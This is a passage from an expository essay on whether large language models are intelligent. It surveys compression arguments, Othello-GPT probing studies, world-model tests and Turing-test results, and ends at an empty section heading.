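
Sutskever goes further than the equation, saying that "predicting the next token well means you understand the underlying reality" that led to that token. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) retells his example of a detective story. To predict the murderer's name, a reader has to follow the facts, lies and motives in the plot, because no single guess, such as "the butler", works for every story. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a similar example of a transcript in which a student asks a physics professor a question, and the professor thinks in silence and then answers. Predicting the answer accurately would require some of the physics that the professor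 used.

These examples show that a perfect predictor would need such knowledge, but not that an actual predictor has it, because there is usually an easier way to predict moderately well. Queloz and Beckmann compare two ways of shortening the astronomer Tycho Brahe's catalogue of planetary positions. Johannes Kepler found three laws that can be used to calculate the positions. A stenographer could also shorten the catalogue by abbreviating words that recur in it. Both methods compress the same data, but the stenographer's abbreviations capture only how Brahe wrote, whereas Kepler's laws describe how planets move and can therefore predict where Venus will be next month.

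The words "far enough" in the premise are meant to deal with this problem. Shorthand soon uses up the repetitions in the catalogue, and after that only astronomy can shorten the catalogue further. Nobody knows where that point lies for LLMs, or how much of the remaining unpredictability of text is irreducible. *Know Your Limits* (2025) calls LLMs by far the most effective compressors of language available, but they could still be well short of the limit. An LLM may also have learned a good model of some subjects and only surface patterns in others. The average loss would not reveal this, because it combines easy and hard words.

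The best-known early evidence that a network can learn more than surface patterns by predicting text is the "sentiment neuron". Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network with 4,096 internal units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They then used the values of these units to classify film reviews as positive or negative. One unit alone classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 together. When the researchers fixed this unit at its positive value, the network wrote favourable reviews, and when they fixed it at its negative value, the network wrote mostly complaints, so the network used the unit to produce text. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that the researchers were very surprised, since the training had included no sentiment labels.

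A reviewer's opinion is part of what produces a review, so the result slightly supports the premise. But Radford and colleagues chose product reviews because they wanted a network that represented sentiment. The network did poorly at judging how closely two image captions were related, a task remote from anything in its training. Opinions are also easy to detect from words such as "best" and "horrendous". The structure of a physical process or a chess position is a harder test, which researchers have since tried with Othello-GPT and similar networks.

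### What separates an LLM from gzip

Some researchers think that an LLM that has captured a good deal of structure is therefore intelligent, though this may not follow. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports a talk in which the AI researcher Jack Rae argued that the ability to compress is a synonym for intelligence. The Hutter Prize, which Marcus Hutter set up in 2006 for the best compression of a file of Wikipedia text, rests on the same idea, according to *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025). The prevailing view, according to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about LLMs, is the weaker one that effective compression can give rise to intelligence.

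In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how many bits per character 31 LLMs needed to encode recent web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, and compared the results with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks. Models that needed fewer bits scored higher, and the relation was almost linear, with a correlation of about −0.95 in each area. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) later tested a wider range of programming tasks and found a logarithmic relation instead. In both studies, models that compressed better tended to be more capable.

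Huang and colleagues used "intelligence" to mean the average benchmark score, so their result links compression to test performance and leaves open what the scores mean. They tested mainly base models because a network no longer models arbitrary text after instruction tuning, and so stops being a general-purpose compressor. But it does not become less intelligent in any ordinary sense, and most people would find it more capable, which is a reason not to treat compression and intelligence as synonyms. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) notes another mismatch, since an LLM with tools and feedback can do much more than the network alone, and extends the measure of compression to the whole system.

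A more direct objection is that many simple methods find useful structure without labels, and nobody calls them intelligent. Gzip finds repeated strings and frequent symbols. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which data vary most. If it is given the arm lengths, leg lengths and heights of a thousand people, it produces one number, roughly "size", that accounts for most of the variation. Clustering can sort a shop's customers into groups that the owner had not thought of. If learning a useful model without supervision were enough for intelligence, all of these methods would be intelligent. Defenders of the argument have to say what else an LLM has, and there are three obvious candidates.

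Breadth of application distinguishes an LLM from simpler methods only if the LLM also finds something substantial in each field. An LLM deals with law, cookery and chemistry, while a clustering of customers concerns only customers. But gzip accepts any file, and principal component analysis works on stock prices as well as body measurements.

**Depth.** Queloz and Beckmann treat understanding as a matter of degree. Gzip captures real but shallow patterns in which strings recur. A table of common word sequences goes a little deeper, a grasp of English grammar much deeper, and a model of the events the text describes deeper still. They argue that compression is the "shadow" of understanding and that one should ask what structure a system has captured. LLMs do capture deeper structure than gzip, at least as far as grammar. But depth alone is not sufficient for intelligence, because a weather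 simulation contains very deep structure and can only simulate the weather.

**Reuse.** Radford and colleagues' network needed only 11 labelled examples to match an earlier system trained on 6,920, because it already had a unit for the distinction marked by the labels. Lake and colleagues admired a similar ability in people, who can immediately pursue a new goal in *Frostbite* once they understand the game. Simple methods also allow some reuse. Delétang and colleagues mention that other researchers got good results classifying texts with gzip, by checking which known texts help to compress a new one.

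Reuse is the most convincing of the three, since it connects the model to problems that were not in the system's training. But it needs the other two, because reusing a shallow pattern achieves little, and reusing a deep one in a single field makes a specialist program. The most defensible form of the premise is that a system is intelligent to the extent that it captures deep structure in many fields and reuses it on new problems. This places gzip near the bottom of the scale without a special rule to exclude it.

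In this form the premise doesn't involve supervision, so a network that had learned the same structure from labelled examples would be just as intelligent. The absence of labels is still evidence about where the structure came from. Deep Blue's engineers put their own chess knowledge into the program, whereas the network learned its sentiment unit without anyone designing it.

The revised premise fits Lake and colleagues' view of intelligence well and Chollet's less well, since he also considers how much experience the learning took. It also makes the conclusion depend on how well LLMs cope with new problems. Sutskever became more cautious about this. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that the models of the time "generalize dramatically worse than people". The Decoder (2025) reports his clarification that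 larger models would keep improving but that "something important" would still be missing. His lecture was about what an ideal compressor would extract, so these remarks do not contradict it, but they do suggest that he thought actual networks were some distance from the ideal.

### Learning from human text

Another objection is that text is full of human thought. Someone chose each word in the training data, usually for a reason, so an LLM learns from billions of worked examples even though nobody labelled them. On this view, the learning is "unsupervised" only in a technical sense. The concepts of gravity, debt and sarcasm were in the text before the network trained on it, whereas people had to discover or invent them from material that was much harder to learn from.

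One reply is that people learn from other people too. A physics student learns mechanics from a textbook instead of rediscovering it, and this doesn't count against her intelligence. Text also contains more than its authors' reasoning. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of doctors who write down how each patient's illness developed. They can record that a cough came before a fever without having a theory of the disease. A network that predicts such notes accurately might have to form a theory, and it could in principle learn regularities that every doctor had missed. The list of products and primes is an extreme example, since its author only had to multiply.

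Learning a concept that the text already expresses clearly is a smaller achievement than discovering it, so the objection does show that an LLM's knowledge of physics is weak evidence that the same procedure could have discovered physics from raw observations. But it doesn't show that the trained network lacks the structure. The premise is about what a system has captured and can reuse, and a model of gravity is equally useful whoever first worked it out.

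Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a more radical doubt in 2020, with a story about an octopus. Two people live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, though it has never seen the islands. It then cuts in and answers in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it has no useful reply, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with anything in the world.

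Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because nothing in its training links words to what they stand for. In 2021 Bender and three co-authors gave this view its slogan by calling a language model a "stochastic parrot" that strings words together by their probabilities, without reference to meaning.

The bear example proves less than it seems to, because the octopus fails partly from having listened to only two people, who never discussed bears. An LLM has trained on many accounts of bear attacks and can give sensible advice about them. The remaining claim is that even good advice would mean nothing to the LLM that produced it.

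Whether that is so depends on what gives words their meaning, as Millière and Buckner explain in their survey. On one influential theory, a name refers to a person because a chain of use leads back to an occasion when someone first gave the name. This would explain how people who know little about Aristotle can still refer to him. Some philosophers argue that an LLM's words inherit reference from human text in the same way. Critics reply that each speaker in the chain must intend to use the name as others did, and it is unclear whether an LLM can intend anything. On another theory, a word gets its meaning from its role among other concepts, so "perpetual motion machine" can have a meaning even though no such machine exists. Text provides plenty of evidence about these roles, but correlations between words may not be enough to constitute them.

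We can assess the model-building argument without settling this dispute. Suppose the octopus had worked out from years of messages how storms, ropes and coconuts depend on one another, well enough to predict what would happen in situations that neither islander had described. It would have a model with the right structure even if its words referred to nothing. Bender and Koller's argument is then a reason to doubt that the octopus means what it writes, but it is a reason to doubt the octopus's intelligence only if intelligence requires meaning in their sense.

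People also use "parrot" for a simpler accusation, that LLMs repeat stored text. Ned Block imagined a machine that does this, holding a conversation by looking up each reply in a gigantic database of possible exchanges. Millière and Buckner point out that LLMs memorise some passages word for word, but can memorise only a limited amount and demonstrably produce text that is absent from their training data. A sceptic can still hold that LLMs manage only problems that closely resemble familiar ones, but that is a claim about generalisation, which experiments can test.

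### "Only predicting the next word"

People often treat the remark that an LLM only predicts the next word as a complete objection to calling it intelligent. Millière and Buckner reject this as the redescription fallacy. *Can LLMs really be intelligent?* gives a counterexample. Suppose a person in a closed box is given a text and passes out one word at a time. From outside, the procedure is the same as with an LLM, but the person is intelligent. This shows that word-by-word output is compatible with intelligence, though not that everything producing such output is intelligent.

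In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), Scott Alexander compares training with evolution. Natural selection shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, but a person solving an equation is not thinking about either. He argues that training a network to predict text likewise need not make it work by consulting word frequencies. He cites research at Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break, a nearly pure case of next-token prediction. The network tracks its position in the line along spiral-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares positions by rotating these curves.

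The same fallacy can also lead to the opposite conclusion. Someone who says "it was trained to predict physics, so it must understand physics" is inferring what a network contains from its training objective. Alexander thinks that LLMs probably contain something like a model of the world, but the comparison with evolution gives no reason to expect this in any particular case, since evolution also produced animals that get by on a few crude reflexes. Training for prediction favours whatever reduces the loss, whether that is a model of the subject or a collection of shortcuts.

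### The algorithm or the trained network

The model-building argument is about "a system" that captures structure and reuses it. In an LLM, the training algorithm captures structure by adjusting the network's weights, and the trained network reuses it. The algorithm is a fairly short program that contains no facts about physics or French. The network contains the results of training, but its weights stay fixed in ordinary use. A human brain does both jobs at once, so the question of which part to call intelligent hardly arises for people.

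Sutskever's theory supports attributing intelligence to the network rather than to the search that found it. *A Theory of Unsupervised Learning* points out that a program's score under the theory does not depend on how it was found. Trying every possible program in turn would be mindless, but if it found the same network, the network would get the same score. Chollet instead attributes intelligence to whatever turns experience into skill.

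Compression can be measured in a way that suits either side, depending on whether one wants to credit the learner or what it has learned. Delétang and colleagues credited what was learned, by counting the bits in the finished network together with the bits in the data it encodes. They also describe a second method, which they did not use because of the computation it requires. It counts only the training program and the prediction errors made during learning, so a learner that improves quickly gets a low total. The finished weights add nothing to that total because the receiver can reproduce them by repeating the training.

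Another objection is that a deployed LLM's weights no longer change, so if intelligence involves learning, the model people talk to is at most a record of past learning.

A model can adapt to new data without changing its weights, which the objection overlooks. Chinchilla had trained on text, so when it compressed photographs and speech, it had to pick up their regularities from the data it was compressing. Delétang and colleagues found that within sequences of 2,048 bytes, compression generally improved quickly as the model processed more of the sequence, even though its weights stayed fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning. It resembles how a person might work out the rules of a card game by watching a few rounds.

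In-context learning is limited by how much text a network can take in at once, and it does not change the network's weights. A deployed LLM therefore learns within a task but carries skills over to later tasks only through notes or further training. How much this matters depends on how intelligence is defined. People with severe amnesia cannot form lasting new memories, but they can still reason and hold a conversation, and few would say they have lost their intelligence. If intelligence is having a rich model of the world and using it on new problems, fixed weights do not rule it out. If it is continuing to acquire lasting skills, the trained network alone does not have it, and the larger system that includes the developers' training runs is a better candidate.

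## Whether language models contain models of the world

The model-building argument assumes that a network has to capture some of the structure behind its data to predict those data well enough. Researchers have tested this by looking inside trained networks and by checking whether the networks' outputs are consistent with one another. The clearest results come from small networks that learned a single game or the streets of a single city, because researchers know what a correct model of that game or city would contain. Tests on general-purpose LLMs are more recent and have produced more mixed results.

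### What counts as a world model

Engineers often call any pattern of activity inside a network a "representation". Millière and Buckner also require that the pattern carry information about some feature of the world and that the network use that information, so that changing the pattern changes the output in a way that fits the feature. They say a network has a world model only if the relations among these patterns also mirror relations in the domain and the network's success depends on this match.

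Perfect answers would not show that a network contains a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that a program could predict every tic-tac-toe board by looking up the moves in a table. They define a world model as a simplified picture of the world that a simple function can read from the network's internal state. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the picture might be the robot's position on a floor plan. The function has to be simple because a complicated one could work out the position by itself, so its success would reveal little about the network.

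Two further tests exclude trivial cases. First, the picture should not be equally easy to read from the network's input. Statistics about which words occur together already contain a rough map of the world's geography, so finding such a map inside an LLM does not prove that the network worked it out. Second, the picture should not simply be part of the output. A network that labels reviews as positive or negative has to represent sentiment, whereas Radford and colleagues' network only had to predict characters.

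World models also differ in what they can do. A static map records the current state of the domain and guides the next output. A globally coherent model also satisfies the constraints of the whole domain, such as that two routes to the same street corner leave a driver in the same place. A model that can be used for planning lets a system work out what several actions would lead to before it takes any of them. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition requires only a static map.

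### Probes and interventions

Suppose an LLM has to continue "The keys to the cabinet". The correct verb is "are", but a network that matched the verb to the nearest noun would write "is". A researcher wants to know whether the network records whether the subject is singular or plural.

The researcher runs many sentences through the network and saves its internal state at one layer, which is the list of numbers computed by that stage. An actual state has hundreds or thousands of numbers, but suppose it has two, usually close to (3, 1) after plural subjects and (1, 3) after singular ones. The researcher then trains a probe, a small separate program that predicts from the state whether the subject is singular or plural. The probe could subtract the second number from the first and predict "plural" if the result is positive. If it also predicts correctly for sentences outside its training data,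 the state carries the information.

The network might still not use that information. To find out, the researcher runs "The keys to the cabinet" again and changes the state from (3, 1) to (1, 3) partway through the computation. If the prediction changes from "are" to "is", the network was using the information; if it stays "are", the network was not. Researchers often make a random change of the same size for comparison, since almost any damage to a network can disturb its output. Millière and Buckner report that erasing information about grammatical number in actual language models impairs subject-verb agreement.

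The method can also trace mistakes. A network might write "are" after a singular subject while the probe reads "plural". If changing the state to singular corrects the verb, the network had probably recorded the subject's number wrongly. Millière and Buckner hold that a state represents something only if it can be wrong about it. On the theories they discuss, a state can be wrong only about what it has the function of tracking, and a network's states get their functions from training.

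It is harder to explain how an LLM could represent facts about the world than how it learns grammar, because pretraining rewards a network for predicting text, whether or not the text is true. Raphaël Millière and Dimitri Coelho Mollo have argued that post-training can fill this gap, since people rating responses tend to prefer accurate ones. If they are right, an LLM does not need a camera or a body to represent the world.

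### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. Because discs can change colour many times, a list of the moves does not directly show who holds which square.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello games. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square on which players can place a disc. It never saw a board or the rules, and its only task was to predict the next move. After it had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test for memorisation, the researchers chose one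 of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time in games it could not have seen.

The researchers then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. The best probe got 1.7% of the squares wrong, compared with 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. This probe was itself a small neural network. Linear probes, which only multiply the numbers in the state by fixed weights and add them up, got more than 20% wrong. A sceptic could suspect that the more complicated probe was working out part of the board itself instead of reading it from the network.

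Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this doubt. They found that Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. This makes sense because the rules are the same for both players. When they relabelled the squares this way, a linear probe read 99.6% of them correctly.

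Experiments that altered this record showed that the network uses it. In each of 1,000 positions, Li and colleagues changed the colour of one disc in the network's internal state, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. On average, the network wrongly included or left out 0.12 moves per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the state alone. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game can produce, with an average of 0.06 errors. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding a single list of numbers to the state at each layer. They could also erase a disc, after which the network predicted moves as if the square were empty.

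The Othello result holds across several types of network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board and developed very similar features.

Othello-GPT therefore has at least a static map of the board, but it does not always need the map. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where a probe could first read the whole board correctly. As the board fills up, a larger share of the empty squares are legal moves, so simple local cues may be enough to identify them. Changing discs in the internal state still changed the predictions late in the game, which suggests that the network combines these shortcuts with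 the map.

Later research, which Millière and Buckner summarise, suggests that the map comes from a "bag of heuristics". The network appears to combine many local rules, some of which conflict, into a statistically reliable answer, rather than using one compact procedure to update the board. This is a good reason to doubt that Othello-GPT has discovered the rules of Othello as a person would state them, but a weaker reason to doubt that it has a model of the board, because many rough rules can together produce an accurate picture. The heuristics may fail in unusual positions, however, so the network's behaviour there is important evidence.

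### Accurate predictions from incoherent maps

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) looked for such failures in transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The transformers nearly always proposed legal turns, so they seemed to have learned the layout of the streets.

A driver who knows the streets has the same options at a given corner, whichever route led there. The researchers therefore tested whether a network would accept the same continuations after two different routes to the same place. A network trained on random routes did so 100% of the time when they checked only the next turn. The score fell to 50% when they checked longer continuations, which revealed an inconsistency that the next-turn test had missed.

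The map reconstructed from the networks' routes was also incoherent, with streets that do not exist. In another test, the researchers forced detours by replacing some of a network's turns with other legal ones. The networks often failed to reach the destination, although a driver with a correct map would have found another way.

The same tests gave a different result for Othello. A network trained on random games passed and kept making almost only legal moves no matter how often the researchers replaced its chosen move with another, but a network trained on championship games failed as soon as they began replacing its moves. Li and colleagues had already found the championship version of Othello-GPT less accurate. Its top move was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the best probe got 9.4% of the squares wrong.

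One explanation is that expert players reach only a narrow range of positions, while random games reach many unusual ones. A network trained only on expert games can do well on them with rules that fail in other positions. But the championship dataset was also much smaller, with about 112,000 training games instead of 20 million, so the comparison does not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. The distinction matters for LLMs because their training text is enormous but may lack variety, since people write mostly about situations that arise or seem worth mentioning.

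A network can predict accurately without having found the law behind its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on planetary orbits simulated with Newton's law of gravitation, and it learned to predict the planets' positions well. The same law determines the force on each planet, but when the researchers trained the network further to predict these forces, its predictions did not follow the law, and the formula that best fit them changed from one set of solar systems to another.

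Predicting orbits does not require Newton's law. Astronomers used Kepler's laws, which do not involve forces, for decades before Newton explained why they hold. The network might likewise have learned real regularities in the orbits without learning the deeper law. In terms of the model-building argument, it would have compressed the data, but not enough to need Newton's law.

### Tests on general-purpose language models

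Othello-GPT was trained only on records of Othello games, whereas an LLM learns about thousands of subjects at once. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg speculate that researchers can hope to find at most local world models in an LLM, which operate only when the text concerns a particular domain. Recent experiments have looked for such models using mechanics, simulated environments, descriptions of space and small worlds that exist only in the prompt.

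In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a small Llama 3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table". Linear probes identified the spatial relation almost perfectly. This is weak evidence of a world model, because a probe could succeed by detecting the word "above" in the sentence.

The geometry of the internal states is more informative. Tehenan and colleagues took the average state for each spatial relation and kept only the few directions in which the states varied most. In this reduced space, "above" and "below" pointed in nearly opposite directions, and "left" was roughly at right angles to both. Adding the directions for "above" and "left" gave a direction 0.9 degrees from the one for "above and to the left". In the full space the angle was about 66 degrees, so this structure is only a small part of what the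 states contain. The researchers also report that they could steer the model's output by shifting its state along these directions. They studied fixed arrangements of objects, so the experiment is evidence of a static map at most.

**Worlds made up in the prompt.** An LLM may have read many descriptions of real places, so researchers can test it on a newly invented place, which it cannot have memorised. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) placed the names of fruits on the points of a grid. They gave an LLM only a list of the fruits visited on a random walk, with each step leading to a neighbouring point. After 48 to 80 steps, the list contains a good deal of information about which fruits are neighbours. The model had to say which fruit lay two steps to the right of another, after seeing a few examples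 of such pairs.

In earlier studies, LLMs given a random walk through a grid of fruits arranged the fruits' names internally in the shape of the grid, yet failed at tasks that depended on it. Matsutani and colleagues found that nine models improved when the prompt also included complete solved examples, each with its own random walk and the fruits in different places. These examples could not have revealed where any fruit was in the new grid.

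In the three models examined most closely, probes could recover the grid equally well with or without solved examples in the prompt. But when Matsutani and colleagues erased the grid from the internal state, the answers suffered more if the prompt contained solved examples. So the models had built a map in both cases but used it more when examples showed how to use a similar one. Better use of the map accounted for only part of the improvement, since solved examples can also teach shortcuts such as eliminating unlikely candidates. The researchers studied only a static map, the fixed layout of the grid, but the models had built it without any change to their weights.

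**Pulleys.** Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, borrowed a test that psychologists use to study how people imagine machines. A pulley system has a mechanical advantage of 2 if it halves the force needed to lift a weight but requires pulling twice as much rope. The researchers described 810 pulley systems in computer code for drawing diagrams and asked four LLMs for the mechanical advantage, which was always a whole number from 1 to 5. The best model, GPT-4o, was right 26.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The models ignored irrelevant details such as ceiling height, but their estimates mostly followed the number of pulleys, a sensible rule of thumb that fails when some pulleys only redirect the rope.

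The researchers then paired each working system with a random jumble of the same parts and asked which had the greater mechanical advantage. The models chose the working system 80.7% of the time on average, but they often gave false reasons for their choices. In one case, GPT-4 wrote that the working system had more pulleys, although both had three. In a final test, the parts of the other system were properly connected but arranged so that pulling the rope could not lift the weight. The two models tested chose correctly 50.8% of the time, no better than chance.

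These models could apparently distinguish an orderly layout from a jumbled one without representing how force passes through it, which is at most a crude static map. Robertson and Wolff tested only the models' answers, not the networks' internal workings. The newest model they tested dates from 2024, so the low scores are poor evidence about LLMs in late 2026. The design remains useful because it distinguishes a model of a mechanism from a rule of thumb by changing the one detail that makes the mechanism work.

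**Simulated environments.** To plan, a system needs to know what an action would change. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether LLMs could simulate the environment in text-based tasks. In one task, an agent moves through a house by typing commands, such as one to open a drawer, and a program describes what happens. The LLM had to predict that description word for word. After seeing three examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 77% of the descriptions right. A much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B, got 99.9% right after training on records of tens of thousands of attempts at such tasks. It reached 98.6% in a simulated science laboratory, but only 79% on a shopping website.

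To test whether small errors add up over many steps, the researchers had agents complete whole tasks in the simulation, then repeated their actions in the real environment. In the house, the repeated actions succeeded 96% as often as agents that worked in the real environment from the start. On the shopping website, the figure was 67%. Much of the shortfall came from search results, which depend on what the shop stocks. For agents based on GPT-4o, giving the simulation real search results at the start raised the figure from 56% to nearly 100%. The network seems to have lacked facts about the shop more than the ability to keep the simulation consistent.

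The researchers also used the shopping task to test planning. A purchase ends the task and cannot be undone, so they had agents try each purchase in the simulation first and go ahead only if it predicted success. With up to four checks, the success rate rose from 29% to 34% for GPT-4o and from 61% to 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Further checks helped only some agents.

A system that tests an action on a model before taking it uses the model to plan. Here, though, the researchers trained one network to be the simulator and wrote the checking step themselves. The experiment shows that LLMs can supply a model good enough to plan with, but not whether an LLM plans this way on its own. Similarly, Millière and Buckner note that there is no evidence that Othello-GPT plays out future moves in search of a win, and since the main version was trained on random games, doing so would not have helped it.

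### World models and understanding

Many people take a world model as a sign of understanding. The AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote in 2023 that he was comfortable saying LLMs understand the world to some extent, citing Othello-GPT as a compelling demonstration. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) argues that tracking a system's states and predicting how they change is not enough for understanding, though it does not deny that AI systems could understand things.

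The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter imagined a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after falling and are arranged to test whether a number is prime. If someone sets it to test 641, the dominoes on one path never fall, because they would fall only if the machine found a divisor. A model that tracks every domino can predict this, but the only explanation it can provide for why a domino on that path stayed up is that none of its neighbours fell. The better explanation is that 641 is prime, and a list of fallen and standing dominoes contains nothing about prime numbers.

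Their other examples are similar. The mathematician Henri Poincaré observed that someone can check every step of a proof without seeing why the steps come in that order. A person can also picture Niels Bohr's model of the atom, with electrons jumping between fixed orbits, without knowing that Bohr proposed it to explain why atoms give off light only at certain frequencies. To that person, the fixed orbits look arbitrary.

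An obvious reply is that a world model can include abstract facts, such as whether the number in the machine is prime. Gupta and Pruthi answer that the theory would then be impossible to refute, because its defenders could explain away any failure of understanding by adding another abstract state to the model. The theory would explain understanding only by first including that understanding in the model.

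This criticism is fair when someone adds such states to a theory after the fact, but it is weaker against experiments on networks. Researchers can test whether a network that predicts the dominoes represents primality by training a probe to detect it, then changing the state to see whether the predictions change accordingly. A network with such a state could predict the outcome for a new number without following each domino, and might do the same for a machine with a different layout. The domino example should therefore lead researchers to ask which structure a network has captured rather than to stop looking for world models.

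The answer also depends on the kind of understanding in question. The model-building argument requires a system to capture structure and reuse it, and a network could do that with Bohr's atom without any information about the problem Bohr faced. LLMs may often have the reverse difficulty. Textbooks explain at length why Bohr proposed his theory, so an LLM could repeat the explanation without having a reusable model of the atom. Similarly, the models in Robertson and Wolff's experiments could write about mechanical advantage but could not predict whether pulling a particular rope would lift the weight.

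## The argument that solving hard problems is intelligence

People usually judge someone's intelligence by what that person can do, knowing little about what happens inside their head. The problem-solving argument applies this standard to machines and holds that solving a wide range of hard problems is enough to make a system intelligent. LLM-based systems have now passed a version of Turing's test and proved theorems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, so the dispute is increasingly about what such performance is evidence of.

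### Turing's test

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging machines by their performance in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He thought the question of whether machines can think was "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which. A computer then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether it could play the part well enough to fool the judge. He predicted that in about fifty years an average judge, after five minutes of questions, would identify the computer correctly no more than 70% of the time.

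Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, argues that Turing described how people come to treat something as intelligent but left open what intelligence is. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. An ordinary person chatting with a program may notice nothing odd, while an expert looking for weaknesses may expose it quickly. Turing had something like the expert's probing in mind when he compared his imitation game to an oral examination, which shows whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

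Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the best-known recent version of the test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then chose the one that seemed human. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, judges chose it over the real person 73% of the time. Without those instructions, they chose it 36% of the time. They chose ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's remarks into questions, 23% of the time.

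The result shows that an LLM can imitate a person convincingly for five minutes. It is weak evidence of intelligence, because success depends partly on acting and on how suspicious the judge is. In 2014 a much simpler chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled a third of the judges at one event by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and ignorance.

### The case that LLMs already have general intelligence

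In February 2026, two philosophers, a linguist and a computer scientist made a broader case in *Nature*. Their commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), argues that it does. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They rely on behaviour because that is how we judge intelligence in other people. They write that "we infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving" (quoted in the Daily Nous blog post *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*), and that no single test is decisive.

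Philosophers call this kind of reasoning inference to the best explanation. A doctor uses it to diagnose measles from a rash and a fever, which make measles likely without proving it. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. We credit other people with general intelligence because it best explains the range and quality of what they do.
2. LLMs now do many of the same things at a comparable level.
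3. No rival explanation of the LLMs' performance is better.
4. So LLMs probably have general intelligence too.

Chen and colleagues sorted the evidence for the second premise into three levels, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for their university. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, which includes the 73% result. The next is expert performance, such as gold medals in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues held that the best LLMs had reached the first two levels, and pointed out that few people reach the third.

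Chen and colleagues answer many objections by asking whether anyone would apply the same standard to a human. LLMs sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, but people also have false memories and defend them. LLMs have no bodies, but the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and most people would call an alien intelligent even if they knew it only by radio. LLMs act only when prompted, but the Oracle of Delphi also spoke only when asked. LLMs may lack a model of the world, but Chen and colleagues think that having one requires only being able to say what would happen if circumstances were different. That requirement is easier to meet than Millière and Buckner's, which concerns the network's internal states.

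LLMs also need far more data than children do. Chen and colleagues reply that someone who takes ten years to master chess plays as well as someone who reaches the same level in one. They reject Chollet's definition, under which the faster learner is more intelligent, so their reply will not persuade people who accept that definition.

Comparing LLMs with people is a good response to demands for perfection, since people make errors too. It is a weaker response to the objection that LLMs can't do bodily tasks. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, points out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then call it "anthropocentric" to require the bodily tasks among them. The comparison also leaves out a difference in the pattern of errors. Another commenter there observes that a philosophy professor can usually say which questions lie outside their expertise,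 and expects an LLM to be much less predictable. Researchers can measure whether that is true of a particular LLM.

### What AI systems have solved since

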